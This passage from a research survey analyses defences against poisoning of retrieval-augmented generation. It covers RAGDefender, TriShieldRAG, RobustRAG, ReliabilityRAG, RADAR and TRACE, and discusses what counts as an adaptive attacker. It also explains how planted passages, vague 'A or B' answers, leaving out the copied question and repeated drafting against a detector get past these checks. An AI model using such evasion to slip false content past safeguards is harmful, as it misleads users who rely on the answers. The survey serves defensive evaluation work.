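For questions that a single passage can answer, the defence repeatedly merges the most similar passages until two groups remain. To decide which group is poisoned, it picks the five words with the highest TF-IDF scores, which favour words frequent in one passage but rare in the others. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of these words, it uses the size of the larger group as its estimate of the number of poisoned passages. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller group. It can therefore work when most of the passages are poisoned.

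RAGDefender uses another method for questions that need facts from several passages, because the unpoisoned passages cover different subjects. It counts the passages whose similarity to the others is above average for the whole set, by both the mean and the median.

RAGDefender's second stage starts with an estimate, N, of the number of poisoned passages among those retrieved. It finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages and scores each passage by adding up the squared similarities of the selected pairs that include it. It then removes the N passages with the highest scores.

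Suppose the library retrieves three planted passages, the true record and an article about the foundry. The planted passages have similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 to each other. The true record has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them, and all the other similarities are lower. With N = 3, the three most similar pairs contain only planted passages:

- First planted passage: 0.98² + 0.97² ≈ 1.90
- Second planted passage: 0.98² + 0.96² ≈ 1.88
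- Third planted passage: 0.97² + 0.96² ≈ 1.86
- True record and foundry article: 0

RAGDefender removes exactly the planted passages. But if it estimates N = 2, it considers only the closest pair and leaves one planted passage in place. If it estimates N = 4, it considers six pairs, three of which include the true record. The record then scores 3 × 0.6² = 1.08, so RAGDefender removes it along with the planted passages and keeps only the foundry article.

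This method is well suited to PoisonedRAG's passages, whose average similarity to each other on MS MARCO was 0.976, compared with 0.309 for the clean passages. In the main Natural Questions test, the researchers added poisoned passages to a set of five for each question, one that answered it and four that did not. With 20 poisoned passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the generator, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG, which has the generator answer from each passage separately, reduced it only to 69%. RAGDefender took less than a second per question, while RobustRAG took nearly ten seconds on average.

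In the same setup, RAGDefender detected 94% of the poisoned passages (about 19 of 20) and estimated on average that 21.4 passages were poisoned. Since it removes as many passages as it estimates are poisoned, it must also have removed two or three of the five clean ones. Its method for single-passage questions always removes at least one passage, because the smaller of two groups is never empty. Without an attack, this lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2% and did not measurably affect the other models.

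The tests also always include at least one clean passage. If an attacker supplies all five passages that a system retrieves, the defence has no clean passage to keep. RAGDefender did worse in BlendedRAG, another RAG design, where the attack still succeeded on an average of 62% of questions when there were six poisoned passages for every clean one.

The paper tests several attackers who know about the defence. The first four tests used MS MARCO, with two poisoned passages for every clean one:

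| Change to the planted passages | Attack success rate with RAGDefender |
|---|---|
| Less similar to each other | 15% |
| Synonyms substituted | 12% |
| Sentences restructured | 8% |
| All of these combined | 13% |

With the same proportion of unmodified PoisonedRAG passages, the rate was 4% to 10%, depending on the generator, so the changes helped the attacker only slightly, if at all. In a fifth test, on Natural Questions, the attacker planted several groups of passages, each promoting a different false answer. This attack succeeded on 18% of questions, compared with 99% without a defence.

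These are better tests than many defences receive, since each one targets a feature that RAGDefender uses. But the paper does not explain how the attacker reduced the similarity between passages, or how far it fell from 0.976, so the low success rate could be due to a small reduction rather than a strong defence. Jung and colleagues did not test CamoDocs, which is built to spread embeddings apart, against RAGDefender. The tests of RAGDefender also omit an attacker who plants near-copies of the true record. These would form the most similar pairs, so RAGDefender might remove the true record and keep a single false passage.

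### TriShieldRAG

TriShieldRAG, by Mohanty and colleagues, treats agreement as a sign that passages are trustworthy. This 2026 preprint presents three successive checks, or rings:

1. **Ingest Guard** scores each document separately for repetitive wording and suspicious patterns, and blocks it at a score of 0.5 or more. A document that contains the target question word for word gets 0.5 for that alone.
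2. **Retrieval Scorer** calculates a trust score for each remaining passage and drops those below 0.35.
3. **Consensus** asks Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 to answer from the same passages. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise, it drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds a second vote, whose result is final.

The trust score in the second ring is

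trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Source is a rating of where the document came from. Consistency is the share of a passage's words that also occur elsewhere in the retrieved set. Relevance has the lowest weight because an attacker can raise it most directly.

Mohanty and colleagues used the passages released with PoisonedRAG, five for each of 100 target questions, and searched the full corpora. They then repeated the test with an attacker who left out the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title. These are the attack success rates:

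| Defence | Natural Questions, question copied | Natural Questions, question left out | HotpotQA, question copied | HotpotQA, question left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| Perplexity and duplicate filters | 77% | 56% | 85% | 85% |
| TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

The first ring alone accounts for the drop from 79% to 1%. Every poisoned document scored exactly 0.5, and the ring blocked them only because its rule covers scores equal to the threshold. Without the question, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31 and all the documents got through. A third detector, meant to spot unusual embeddings, was inactive because the software never calculated the corpus average it needed.

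In Mohanty and colleagues' table, leaving the question out of the payload lowered success without a defence from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, although they write that doing so "costs the attacker nothing". Success fell only slightly on HotpotQA, where Zou and colleagues had also found that payloads ranked well without the question. Against TriShieldRAG, the same change raised success on Natural Questions from 1% to 62%.

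The preprint describes the defence as harmful on Natural Questions because 62% is higher than 56%. The comparison is not quite like for like, since the undefended system uses one model and the defended system takes a vote among three. On several questions, Claude answered correctly or pointed out the conflict in the evidence, but the two smaller models outvoted it. The four trials also reused the same 100 questions, so they cannot show whether the difference would appear with others. On HotpotQA, the defence made no real difference. The results on both datasets support the more modest conclusion that TriShieldRAG gave no protection once the attacker left out the question.

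### When a minority of poison outweighs the clean passages

Mohanty and colleagues had expected the second ring to work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved passages were poisoned. But the consistency score counts shared words, not passages. Suppose the library retrieves these five passages, reduced to their main words:

| Passage | Words also found in another passage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
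| Planted: mayor, opened, bridge, 1921 | mayor, opened, bridge, 1921 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Planted: bridge, opened, 1921, mayor, ribbon | bridge, opened, 1921, mayor | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| True record: bridge, opened, 1887 | bridge, opened | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Foundry: foundry, cast, bridge, ironwork | bridge | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| List of mayors: mayor, elected, town, names | mayor | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Only two of the five passages are poisoned, but they have the highest scores because they give the same account in similar words. The clean passages share fewer words because they cover different subjects.

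Mohanty and colleagues varied the fraction of poisoned passages to find where poison begins to score higher than clean text on real data. The average scores crossed at 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO, compared with the crossing point of 0.5 they had derived. With five retrieved passages, each poisoned passage adds 0.2 to the fraction. One poisoned passage is therefore just below the crossing point on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and two are above it, while MS MARCO needs three to exceed it. Clean passages on MS MARCO are short web snippets with a lot of standard wording, so they overlap with each other more.

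Mohanty and colleagues also tried to predict the boundary from the average overlap among clean passages, σ_c, and among poisoned ones, σ_p:

boundary ≈ σ_c / (σ_p + σ_c)

The formula gave 0.459, 0.417 and 0.508, far from the measured values on the first two sets. Before the MS MARCO measurement, the same reasoning had led to a prediction that its boundary would be below 0.214. The formula was withdrawn after the measurement, and an operator would have to measure the boundary for each corpus.

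The source rating made the test easier for the defence. The software labelled planted documents as poisoned and rated them 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary documents, which took 0.18 off their trust score. A real attacker would not supply such a label. Even with this advantage for the defence, when four of the five passages were poisoned, a poisoned passage had the highest trust score on 12% of questions in MS MARCO, 32% in Natural Questions and 63% in HotpotQA.

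### Three models reading the same poison

Mohanty and colleagues then fixed the number of poisoned passages reaching the second and third rings on Natural Questions, again with the copied question left out:

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement between models | Questions on which the second retrieval dropped a clean passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
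| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when every passage was poisoned and 99% of the answers were the attacker's. They agreed almost as often when no passage was poisoned, and less when the passages conflicted. This pattern does not fit the preprint's description of agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. High agreement shows only that the passages are consistent, whether or not they are true. Choosing models from different companies did not help, because all three read the same passages.

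The table also shows that with three or more poisoned passages, the third ring never discarded a clean one. This casts doubt on the preprint's explanation of how the last two rings fail together, in which the second ring ranks the clean passage lowest, the models disagree, and the third ring then discards that passage. The third ring discarded clean passages most often when there was no attack, probably because the models had worded the same fact differently. A simpler explanation for the failure under heavy poisoning is that most of the models accepted what they read.

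Mohanty and colleagues conclude that stacking defences that judge the retrieved set as a whole does not make them stronger. This holds for their second and third rings, since enough poisoned passages in the set defeat both. It applies less to TrustRAG, whose memory check uses evidence that the attacker did not write. However, NeoQA shows that such a check adds little when the model has no relevant memory. The conclusion also need not apply when a model answers from each passage separately, because a planted passage then cannot affect the answers drawn from the others.

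## Limiting the influence of any one document

Containment limits how much a planted passage can change the answer, without having to recognise the passage first as a filter does. The usual method is to have the generator answer from each passage separately. One planted passage among ten then controls only one of ten answers, however fluent it is, and any claim it makes that the other passages are wrong cannot affect the answers drawn from them. The protection depends on counting these answers, so it weakens as planted passages make up more of the retrieved set.

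### How RobustRAG combines separate answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the best-known system of this kind. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each. The generator answers the question from each group alone, or outputs "I don't know". The paper offers two methods for combining the answers, because counting identical strings would treat "1887" and "the bridge opened in 1887" as different answers.

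In RobustRAG's keyword method, software extracts the distinct words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A planted passage that repeats "1921" fifty times adds only one to the count. RobustRAG keeps the words and phrases whose count reaches the smaller of α × n and β, where n is the number of answers that did not abstain. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. If six answers say 1887 and one says 1921, the threshold is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so RobustRAG drops 1921. The generator then writes a final answer from the question and the remaining words and phrases, without seeing the passages.

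RobustRAG's decoding method builds an answer one token at a time. At each step, the generator predicts the next token from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities. A single passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If "1887" has a total of 6.0 from the unpoisoned passages and the second-highest token has 1.5, one planted passage cannot close the gap. For long answers, RobustRAG can also require a minimum gap between the top two tokens. If the gap is smaller, it uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

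### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate concerns one question, the k passages that the retriever would return without an attack, and a budget of k′ corrupted passages. The attacker may know the whole system, including the model's parameters, and may give the corrupted passages any content and any rank. A defence has τ-robustness if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that the defence can give under any such attack

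Here a is the reference answer and M scores the response. For short questions, M is 1 if the reference answer appears in the response and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which τ is 1. Because this scoring rule checks only for the reference answer, a certified response may also contain the false one.

Majority voting, which RobustRAG uses for multiple-choice questions, shows how the proof works. Suppose that of ten isolated answers, seven say A, two say B and one abstains. The attacker's best move is to turn votes for A into votes for B:

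| A-votes replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B |

Each replacement narrows the lead by two votes, so a lead of five survives two replacements but not three. This holds whatever the replacement passages contain, because a passage has only one vote.

An attacker who can only add passages is weaker, because the new passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, which the attacker cannot choose. If the three lowest-ranked passages here are the two that support B and the one that abstains, planting three passages leaves seven votes for A and three for B.

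If the system retrieves five passages and all five are poisoned, as nearly happened in the main PoisonedRAG test, no way of combining the answers can recover the missing honest evidence. If it retrieved ten passages, half would still be poisoned. Xiang and colleagues point out that the task makes sense only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, and RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are corrupt.

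Often, few of the retrieved passages are useful. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found in *ReliabilityRAG* that on average only 31% of the Google results retrieved for Natural Questions contained the true answer word for word. If three of ten passages vote for the true answer and the rest abstain, the true answer still wins by two votes to one after an attacker replaces one of those three votes, but it loses if the attacker replaces two.

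The proof for keywords uses similar counting. Some words have enough honest support to survive whatever the attacker does, and others have too little to ever survive. For the rest, the procedure tries every combination the attacker could produce and checks each resulting answer. However, the printed proof misses a case. With four honest answers and one planted answer, the threshold is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the attacker's own words survive with a count of one. The final prompt lists words without their counts, so 1921 would look as well supported as 1887. The software may treat such questions as uncertified.

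### Certified and measured results

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions each from Natural Questions and RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. They retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search. These are the accuracy figures with Mistral-7B as the generator and one corrupted passage:

| Questions and method | No attack | Certified, passage added | Certified, passage altered | Measured under poisoning |
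|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, voting | 81% | 71% | 59% | not reported |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 71% | 38% | 28% | 72% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 62% | 37% | 23% | 56% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61% | 26% | 20% | 64% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 62% | 29% | 13% | 63% |

The attack in the last column is a poisoned passage in the style of PoisonedRAG, with its content repeated ten times. Without a defence, accuracy under this attack was 16% on RealtimeQA and 41% on Natural Questions. RobustRAG kept the attack success rate at or below 15% in every test, including those with injected instructions.

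For keywords on RealtimeQA, the certificate covers 38% of questions, while accuracy under the tested attack was 72%. Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between those figures. A better attack might lower the measured accuracy, and a tighter proof might raise the certified accuracy.

For biographies, which a language model scores from 0 to 100, the paper gives certified scores of 38.8 to 51.2 for its two open models. The lowest is an estimate, because there were too many possible responses to check and the researchers scored a random sample of 100. The worst possible response could score lower than the worst in the sample, so that figure is not strictly a guarantee.

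With ten passages, the keyword method makes eleven model calls instead of one. The calls are short, and the measured running time was 1.6 to 3.7 times that of ordinary RAG. The decoding method took 1.2 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary RAG, but it needs the model's token probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not run the decoding method on GPT-3.5 because it would have required too many calls to the commercial service.

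### Questions that need several passages

Answering from one passage at a time fails when the answer depends on more than one. Suppose a visitor to the library asks who was mayor when the iron bridge opened. One passage gives the opening year as 1887, and another lists the mayors with their dates in office. A model that sees only one of them has to abstain or guess.

Larger groups help if the two passages fall into the same group. With three passages per group, RobustRAG's decoding method recovered the seven points of accuracy it had lost on RealtimeQA. But ten passages then form only four groups, so one planted passage spoils a quarter of the answers, and certified accuracy falls.

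Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder ones into simpler questions and running RobustRAG on each. Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA under attack. The attack succeeded on 1% of questions, but the system answered only 5% correctly. They attribute the low accuracy to an aggressive setting, so the result may overstate how much accuracy a well-tuned version would lose.

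### ReliabilityRAG

ReliabilityRAG also begins by generating a separate answer from each document. A natural language inference model, which classifies two statements as agreeing, contradicting each other or neither, then compares every pair of answers. The system draws a graph with one point per document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other. It looks for the largest set of documents with no lines between them and gives that whole set to the generator.

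Suppose five ranked documents give the answers 1921, 1887, 1887, 1921 and 1887. Lines marking contradictions join each document with 1887 to each document with 1921, so the largest consistent set is documents 2, 3 and 5. If document 5 had no answer, two sets of two would tie, and the system would choose documents 1 and 4, which give 1921, because that set contains the top-ranked document.

The generator reads the selected documents together, so it can write longer answers than RobustRAG's keywords allow. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, its biographies scored 80.1 and the keyword method's scored 61.2. With an injected instruction in the top-ranked document, the scores were 77.9 and 60.4. The gain may not extend to the question about the mayor, because the tested version first removes any document that is not enough to answer the question by itself.

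Shen and colleagues prove three results:

- **With perfect contradiction checks**, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of honest documents whenever they are a majority. This assumes that honest documents never contradict each other and that planted ones contradict all of them.
- **With imperfect checks**, the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are planted and the error rates stay under certain limits.
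- **With sampling**, which they use for large retrieved sets, the system answers from many small random samples of documents and then looks for the largest consistent set of answers. The guarantee depends on most samples being clean.

The conditions on the second result are demanding. With 15 documents, three of them planted, and one choice of the proof's free parameters, the model may wrongly flag contradictions in at most about 2% of pairs of honest documents and miss at most about 25% of real contradictions. The limit on false contradictions tightens as the number of honest documents grows. The model used was about 91% accurate on standard tests and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests use other texts, but the scores give little assurance that the conditions hold.

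The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, and an attacker can break that assumption with one sentence. If a planted document leads to the answer "1887 or 1921", the checker will rarely detect a contradiction with any of the honest answers. Shen and colleagues tested this attack using 50 documents and sampling, with the planted document ranked first. The system selected that document on 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. Accuracy did not fall (it was 57.8%, compared with 55.2% under the ordinary attack), because the generator usually chose the single answer over the vague one.

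In another test, they reversed each contradiction result with a probability of one half, which made the graph random. With an injected instruction in the last of ten documents, accuracy on RealtimeQA was still 51%, compared with 60% with normal checks and 12% without a defence. Much of the protection against a single planted document therefore seems to come from other parts of the procedure, perhaps simply from leaving some documents out.

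In the sampling version, each document is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked above it. An example in the paper gives at least 97.86% confidence that most of the 20 samples are clean when planted documents hold 10% of the weight. A single document in first place holds that much. If the top four of 50 are planted, they hold about 35%, and the guarantee disappears. The experiments with many planted documents put them at the bottom, where the last 20 hold under 4% of the weight. Relying on rank may suit web search, where decades of work against spam make the top places hard to reach. It suits a private index less well, because a PoisonedRAG passage is written to rank first. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank for this reason.

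### RADAR

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, replace the search for a consistent set with a calculation that stays fast for large sets. Each document i gets a label y_i, which is 1 if the system keeps it and 0 if not. The system chooses the labels that minimise

E(y) = Σ [y_i F_i + (1 − y_i) S_i] + Σ M_ij |y_i − y_j|

S_i is the penalty for removing document i, which is high if its answer agrees with many others and the document ranks well. F_i is the penalty for keeping it, which is high if its answer contradicts answers that have wide support. M_ij measures how much the answers from documents i and j agree, so the last term penalises keeping one document and removing the other. This is equivalent to a minimum-cut problem, which involves splitting a network in two by cutting the links with the lowest total capacity, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.

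RADAR solves its formula exactly, but the solution can still keep planted documents. Suppose two honest documents give the answer 1887, a planted one gives 1921, and every score is either 0 or 1. Keeping the honest pair incurs no penalty, so RADAR removes the planted document. If two documents are planted and one is honest, keeping the planted pair incurs no penalty, and the exact solution removes the honest document. Unlike ReliabilityRAG, RADAR has no theorem that bounds the chance of keeping poisoned documents.

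RADAR is designed for web questions whose answers change over time. It stores its previous answer and treats it as one more document, whose weight rises when new documents support it and falls when they contradict it. This takes about a kilobyte per question, compared with tens of megabytes for storing the old documents. However, if a false answer gets through once, the stored copy could help the attacker the next time.

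In a test on 500 questions of this kind, with 50 retrieved documents and poison in first place, the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions with RADAR, 27.5% with ReliabilityRAG and 34.3% with RobustRAG. Accuracy was 63.6%, 53.9% and 45.0% respectively. The two older systems were not designed to work from a growing collection of past documents, as they had to here. On the ordinary RealtimeQA set, again with 50 documents and poison in first place, the attack succeeded on 7% of questions with RADAR, 19% with ReliabilityRAG and 20% with RobustRAG. Chen, Lyu and colleagues also tried the "A or B" attack, and the success rate changed by at most three percentage points.

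### Separating text inside the pipeline

In ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to each other, text in one passage can affect how the model represents a later passage. Dekel and colleagues (2026) proposed using sparse attention to block these links between documents. A planted sentence that calls 1887 a common mistake then cannot alter the model's internal representation of the true record. However, the model still attends to both documents when it writes the answer, so a single passage can have any amount of influence at that stage, and blocking the links provides no certificate by itself.

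A stricter design keeps the model that writes the final answer away from the raw text. RobustRAG's keyword method does this, since its last call receives only words that several answers share. After its first round, RADAR similarly passes on short answers instead of documents. An instruction hidden in a passage can corrupt the answer drawn from that passage, but it does not reach the last model directly. A false date can still reach it, because such a system has to pass on that kind of content. The separation also discards detail. With Mistral-7B, biographies scored 64.8 under the keyword method and 78.4 with ordinary RAG.

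### Controlling who can write

All these methods start from whatever passages are retrieved. An operator can also limit who adds documents to the collection, but researchers have given this approach little attention. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers on attacks that poison the collection and only four on defences that work mainly by protecting the collection's integrity or recording its sources.

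Write permissions stop outsiders from uploading to a private index, but they don't stop an employee who has permission or protect a system that searches the open web. Provenance records show which account added a passage and when. This makes an attack easier to undo, but a correctly recorded source can still be wrong.

Limiting the votes per source addresses the weakness of counting passages. In the vote above, three planted passages could overturn a lead of seven to two. If all three come from one account and each account has one vote, the attacker replaces only one vote and A still wins. The certificate is then expressed as a number of corrupted sources instead of passages. The drawback for the library is that an honest archive holding most of the useful documents would also have only one vote.

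The limit gets weaker as identities get easier to create. An attacker who can register three accounts has three votes again, and the promotional network that Tang and colleagues mapped had far more than three. Separate domains or verified organisations are better units to count because they are harder to obtain than accounts on a publishing platform.

A compromised trusted source is harder to defend against, because the attacker can edit a true passage instead of adding a false one. The edit removes a vote for the right answer and adds one for the wrong answer. The "passage altered" column in the RobustRAG table covers this case, and its figures are 6 to 16 points lower than those for added passages.

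### Tracing and removing poison

Once an attack has succeeded, the operator needs to find the passages responsible, or the same question will produce the same false answer. RAGForensics does this by asking a language model which retrieved texts support a known wrong answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* that, with this method, somebody must first notice that the answer is wrong.

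Their own method, TRACE, described in a preprint, looks for the target answer before anyone complains. It computes how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the generator will write "Yes, the answer is:", using the same kind of gradient as HotFlip. It takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps those that recur in several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each candidate word as the output and raises an alert if the same influential tokens recur. The operator needs access to the generator's parameters.

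TRACE detected over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of six small open models when the attacker planted five passages per question. It identified part of the target answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and over 70% of the time on HotpotQA. On three of the models, it detected at least as many attacks as a rebuilt version of RAGForensics and took 1 to 9 seconds per question, compared with 5 to 17 for RAGForensics.

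At a balanced operating point, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The low false-alarm rates in the paper come from a different setting. False alarms rose from 13% to 39% when at least three honest passages supported the same answer, although this test had only 17 questions. TRACE detects agreement on an answer but cannot distinguish honest agreement from malicious agreement. Even at its most sensitive reported setting, it detects an attack only if a word recurs in at least three passages, so the one-passage attacks described earlier should escape it.

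An operator who suspects that an answer is the attacker's target can search the collection for other passages that assert it. Provenance records then help the operator find whatever else the accounts behind those passages added. When the operator deletes passages from the index, a system like RADAR would also have to discard any stored answers based on them.

### Whether certificates end the contest

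A certificate protects a question whatever the attacker writes, as long as the attacker corrupts no more passages than the certificate allows, so disguises that get past filters do not help. A certificate for one corrupted passage covers CorruptRAG, AuthChain, DenialRAG and any other one-passage attack, including those not yet invented.

A certificate covers attacks only up to a fixed budget of poisoned passages, but the attacker chooses how many to plant. RobustRAG's main tests used a budget of one of the ten retrieved passages, while the standard PoisonedRAG attack plants five. Beyond the budget, the system may hold up or fail completely. The attacker also chooses the question. An average over a test set includes well-documented questions, where the correct answer has a large lead, but an attacker can look for a question that only two honest passages answer.

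An operator cannot certify a live answer, because the calculation needs the reference answer and the passages as they were before the attack. Operators can therefore use this calculation only to evaluate a defence in advance, on test questions. When a user asks a real question, the operator sees the votes but cannot tell whether some come from poisoned passages.

With a certificate, better wording no longer helps an attacker who stays within the budget of corrupted passages. The attacker must instead get more passages retrieved, control more sources or pick a question with less evidence from uncorrupted passages. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend adding defences at the retrieval stage to reduce the number of corrupted passages that reach RobustRAG.

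## What an adaptive attacker is and what a test against one proves

Few of the defences described so far have a certificate. The evidence for the others is that researchers attacked them and mostly failed, so the strength of that evidence depends on how good the attacks were. Many papers report tests against "adaptive" attacks, but they use the word for anything from one reworded sentence to a long search aimed at a particular detector.

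### Knowledge, method and effort

The practice of assuming an informed opponent comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Too many people handle a design for it to remain secret, and replacing a leaked design is slower and harder than changing a key. Defences for RAG rarely have a secret design, because researchers publish them, often with code and default thresholds.

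An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get past it. How dangerous the attacker is depends on how much they know and how freely they can change the attack. Their knowledge can range from the existence of a certain filter to its thresholds and parameters. Mohanty and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work that an evaluator must let the attacker switch strategy in response to the defence, instead of picking an attack from a fixed list.

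Search effort matters too. Suppose an attacker has a copy of a detector, and each new draft of a poisoned passage has a 2% chance of passing it. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of n drafts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

If a detector catches 98% of poisoned drafts, and each draft passes or fails independently, the chance that at least one passes is 2% for one draft, 87% for 100 and 98% for 200. The attacker plants only a draft that passed.

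Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that evaluators should not artificially limit the attacker's computing budget. A modern cipher is secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day only increases the computation an attack needs.

A few extra attempts can greatly change a test's result. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that stops a RAG system from copying private documents word for word. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, an attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts with one question, 5.0% with two, and 48.3% with three, each chosen after seeing the earlier replies. A test that stopped at two questions would have made the filter look effective.

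### The four levels in TRIS

Munir and colleagues define four levels of attacker for their defence, TRIS. TRIS clusters the retrieved passages, checks their openings for a copy of the question, and compares their claims with a model's memory.

| Level | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the defence | Use PoisonedRAG as published |
| 1 | The design of TRIS, but not its settings | Reword the question and write the payload like an encyclopaedia entry |
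| 2 | Also which encoder TRIS uses for clustering | Search for passages that rank well with the retriever and also fall into that encoder's largest cluster |
| 3 | Also the overlap thresholds and the model's answer from memory | Stay under the thresholds and make a false claim that the model finds as plausible as its own answer |

Munir and colleagues tested level 1 but neither of the higher levels, which they call the most important gap in their evaluation. They suggest using several encoders or switching between them against level 2, and varying the threshold randomly between questions against level 3. These choices would work like Kerckhoffs's key, since an operator can change them without redesigning the system. But the number of popular encoders is limited, and an attacker could check a passage against all of them before planting it.

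The levels rank attackers by what they know, not by how they use it. The level 1 tests reworded the question and varied the payloads, but did not include a false answer presented as an update, which the memory check may let through, or any search for passages that pass the filters. They therefore show only how well TRIS withstands some of the easiest attacks available at level 1.

### Hard cases

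Mohanty and colleagues describe the attacker who defeated TriShieldRAG as "adaptive but minimal". The attacker did little more than leave out the copied question, knew one fact about the defence, ran no search and queried no model. It still fits the definition of an adaptive attacker because it made the change in response to what it knew about the defence. Mohanty and colleagues chose a weak attacker on purpose, since a defence that fails against it would fail against anyone who had read the specification. They also point out that the result does not establish the worst case. If TriShieldRAG had survived, the test would have provided little evidence of how it would perform against a more determined attacker.

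An attacker who has a language model reword poisoned passages without having seen the defence is not adaptive. RAGuard's test with passages written by GPT-4 was therefore not adaptive, because the prompt did not mention the filter. An adaptive attacker might have written the same text, so "adaptive" describes how the attacker arrived at a passage, not the passage itself. A passage that gets through shows that the defence failed, whatever the attacker knew, but when a passage is blocked, readers need to know whether the attacker was trying to get past that particular defence. Nasr and colleagues make the same criticism of papers that run a standard search algorithm such as GCG, unchanged, against a new defence.

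Whether a gradient search against a stand-in model is adaptive depends on what it optimises. A search that uses a public retriever only to raise a passage's similarity to the question is not adapted to a perplexity filter. SilentRetrieval's search is, because it penalises perplexity above a limit, but it is not adapted to a defence that uses clustering. A paper therefore needs to name the defence its attack adapts to. Calling the attack "white-box" is not enough, since the white-box version of PoisonedRAG uses the retriever's gradients but is not designed to evade any detector.

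A failed attack is also hard to interpret if it was tuned on a stand-in. Strings tuned to one retriever rarely worked on another, so the attack may have failed because the stand-in differs from the real system, even if the defence is weak. Reporting how well the attack worked against the stand-in helps to tell whether the mismatch or the defence stopped it.

### Earlier defences that failed

Researchers learned to test this way from work on image recognition, where someone can make a model misclassify a picture by changing it slightly. Mohanty and colleagues summarise three studies:

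- In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting such pictures. All ten failed once the attacker optimised against the statistic that the detector measured.
- In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks tailored to each of them succeeded.
- In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen more defences, with the same outcome.

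A defence obfuscates gradients when it hides the slope that an attack follows. It might round every pixel value so that a tiny change to the picture doesn't affect the model's score. A gradient search then stalls, and the defence appears to work even though pictures that fool the model still exist. An attacker who understands the problem can estimate the slope another way.

Of the 32 methods, 30 failed. This is not a fair estimate of how often defences fail in general, because researchers trying to break defences may pick ones that look breakable. Some defences have held up better. Nasr and colleagues note that training an image model on attacks newly optimised during training gave it meaningful robustness to attacks of that kind, while training it on a fixed set did not.

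The pattern continued with language models. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported rates near zero. The defences were designed to stop harmful requests and hidden instructions, so these figures do not carry over directly to defences against false passages.

### How often researchers run adaptive tests

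Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers that test protections for RAG systems, including privacy and copyright as well as poisoning. Two of 32 annotators coded each paper, and an additional reviewer settled disagreements.

The annotators had little concern about adaptive testing in 48 of the 118 papers, or 41%. Among the 47 papers on poisoning, prompt injection and source attribution, the share was 51%, and 45% of those papers listed an adaptive attack among the ways their defence could fail. Research on poisoning therefore does better than research on RAG protection as a whole. However, the survey's category is "adaptive or robustness test", which may also cover tests with generic rewording, so the share of papers with a test that meets the stricter definition could be lower.

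One of the survey's examples shows how loosely people use the term "adaptive". Liu and colleagues cite a detector that missed up to about 96% of poisoned documents under the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which they call an adaptive attack. That attack is tuned to the retriever, so it is adaptive to the detector only if the researchers also changed it to evade the detector.

The survey also counts how many questions the attacker can ask in each paper. The attacker asks one question in 51 papers and does not interact with the system at all in 25. Only 11 papers let the attacker ask several questions and adjust each to the previous replies. The shortage of such attackers is a serious gap in tests of data theft. It matters less for poisoning, where an attacker with a copy of the defence can use it to improve a passage without querying the real system.

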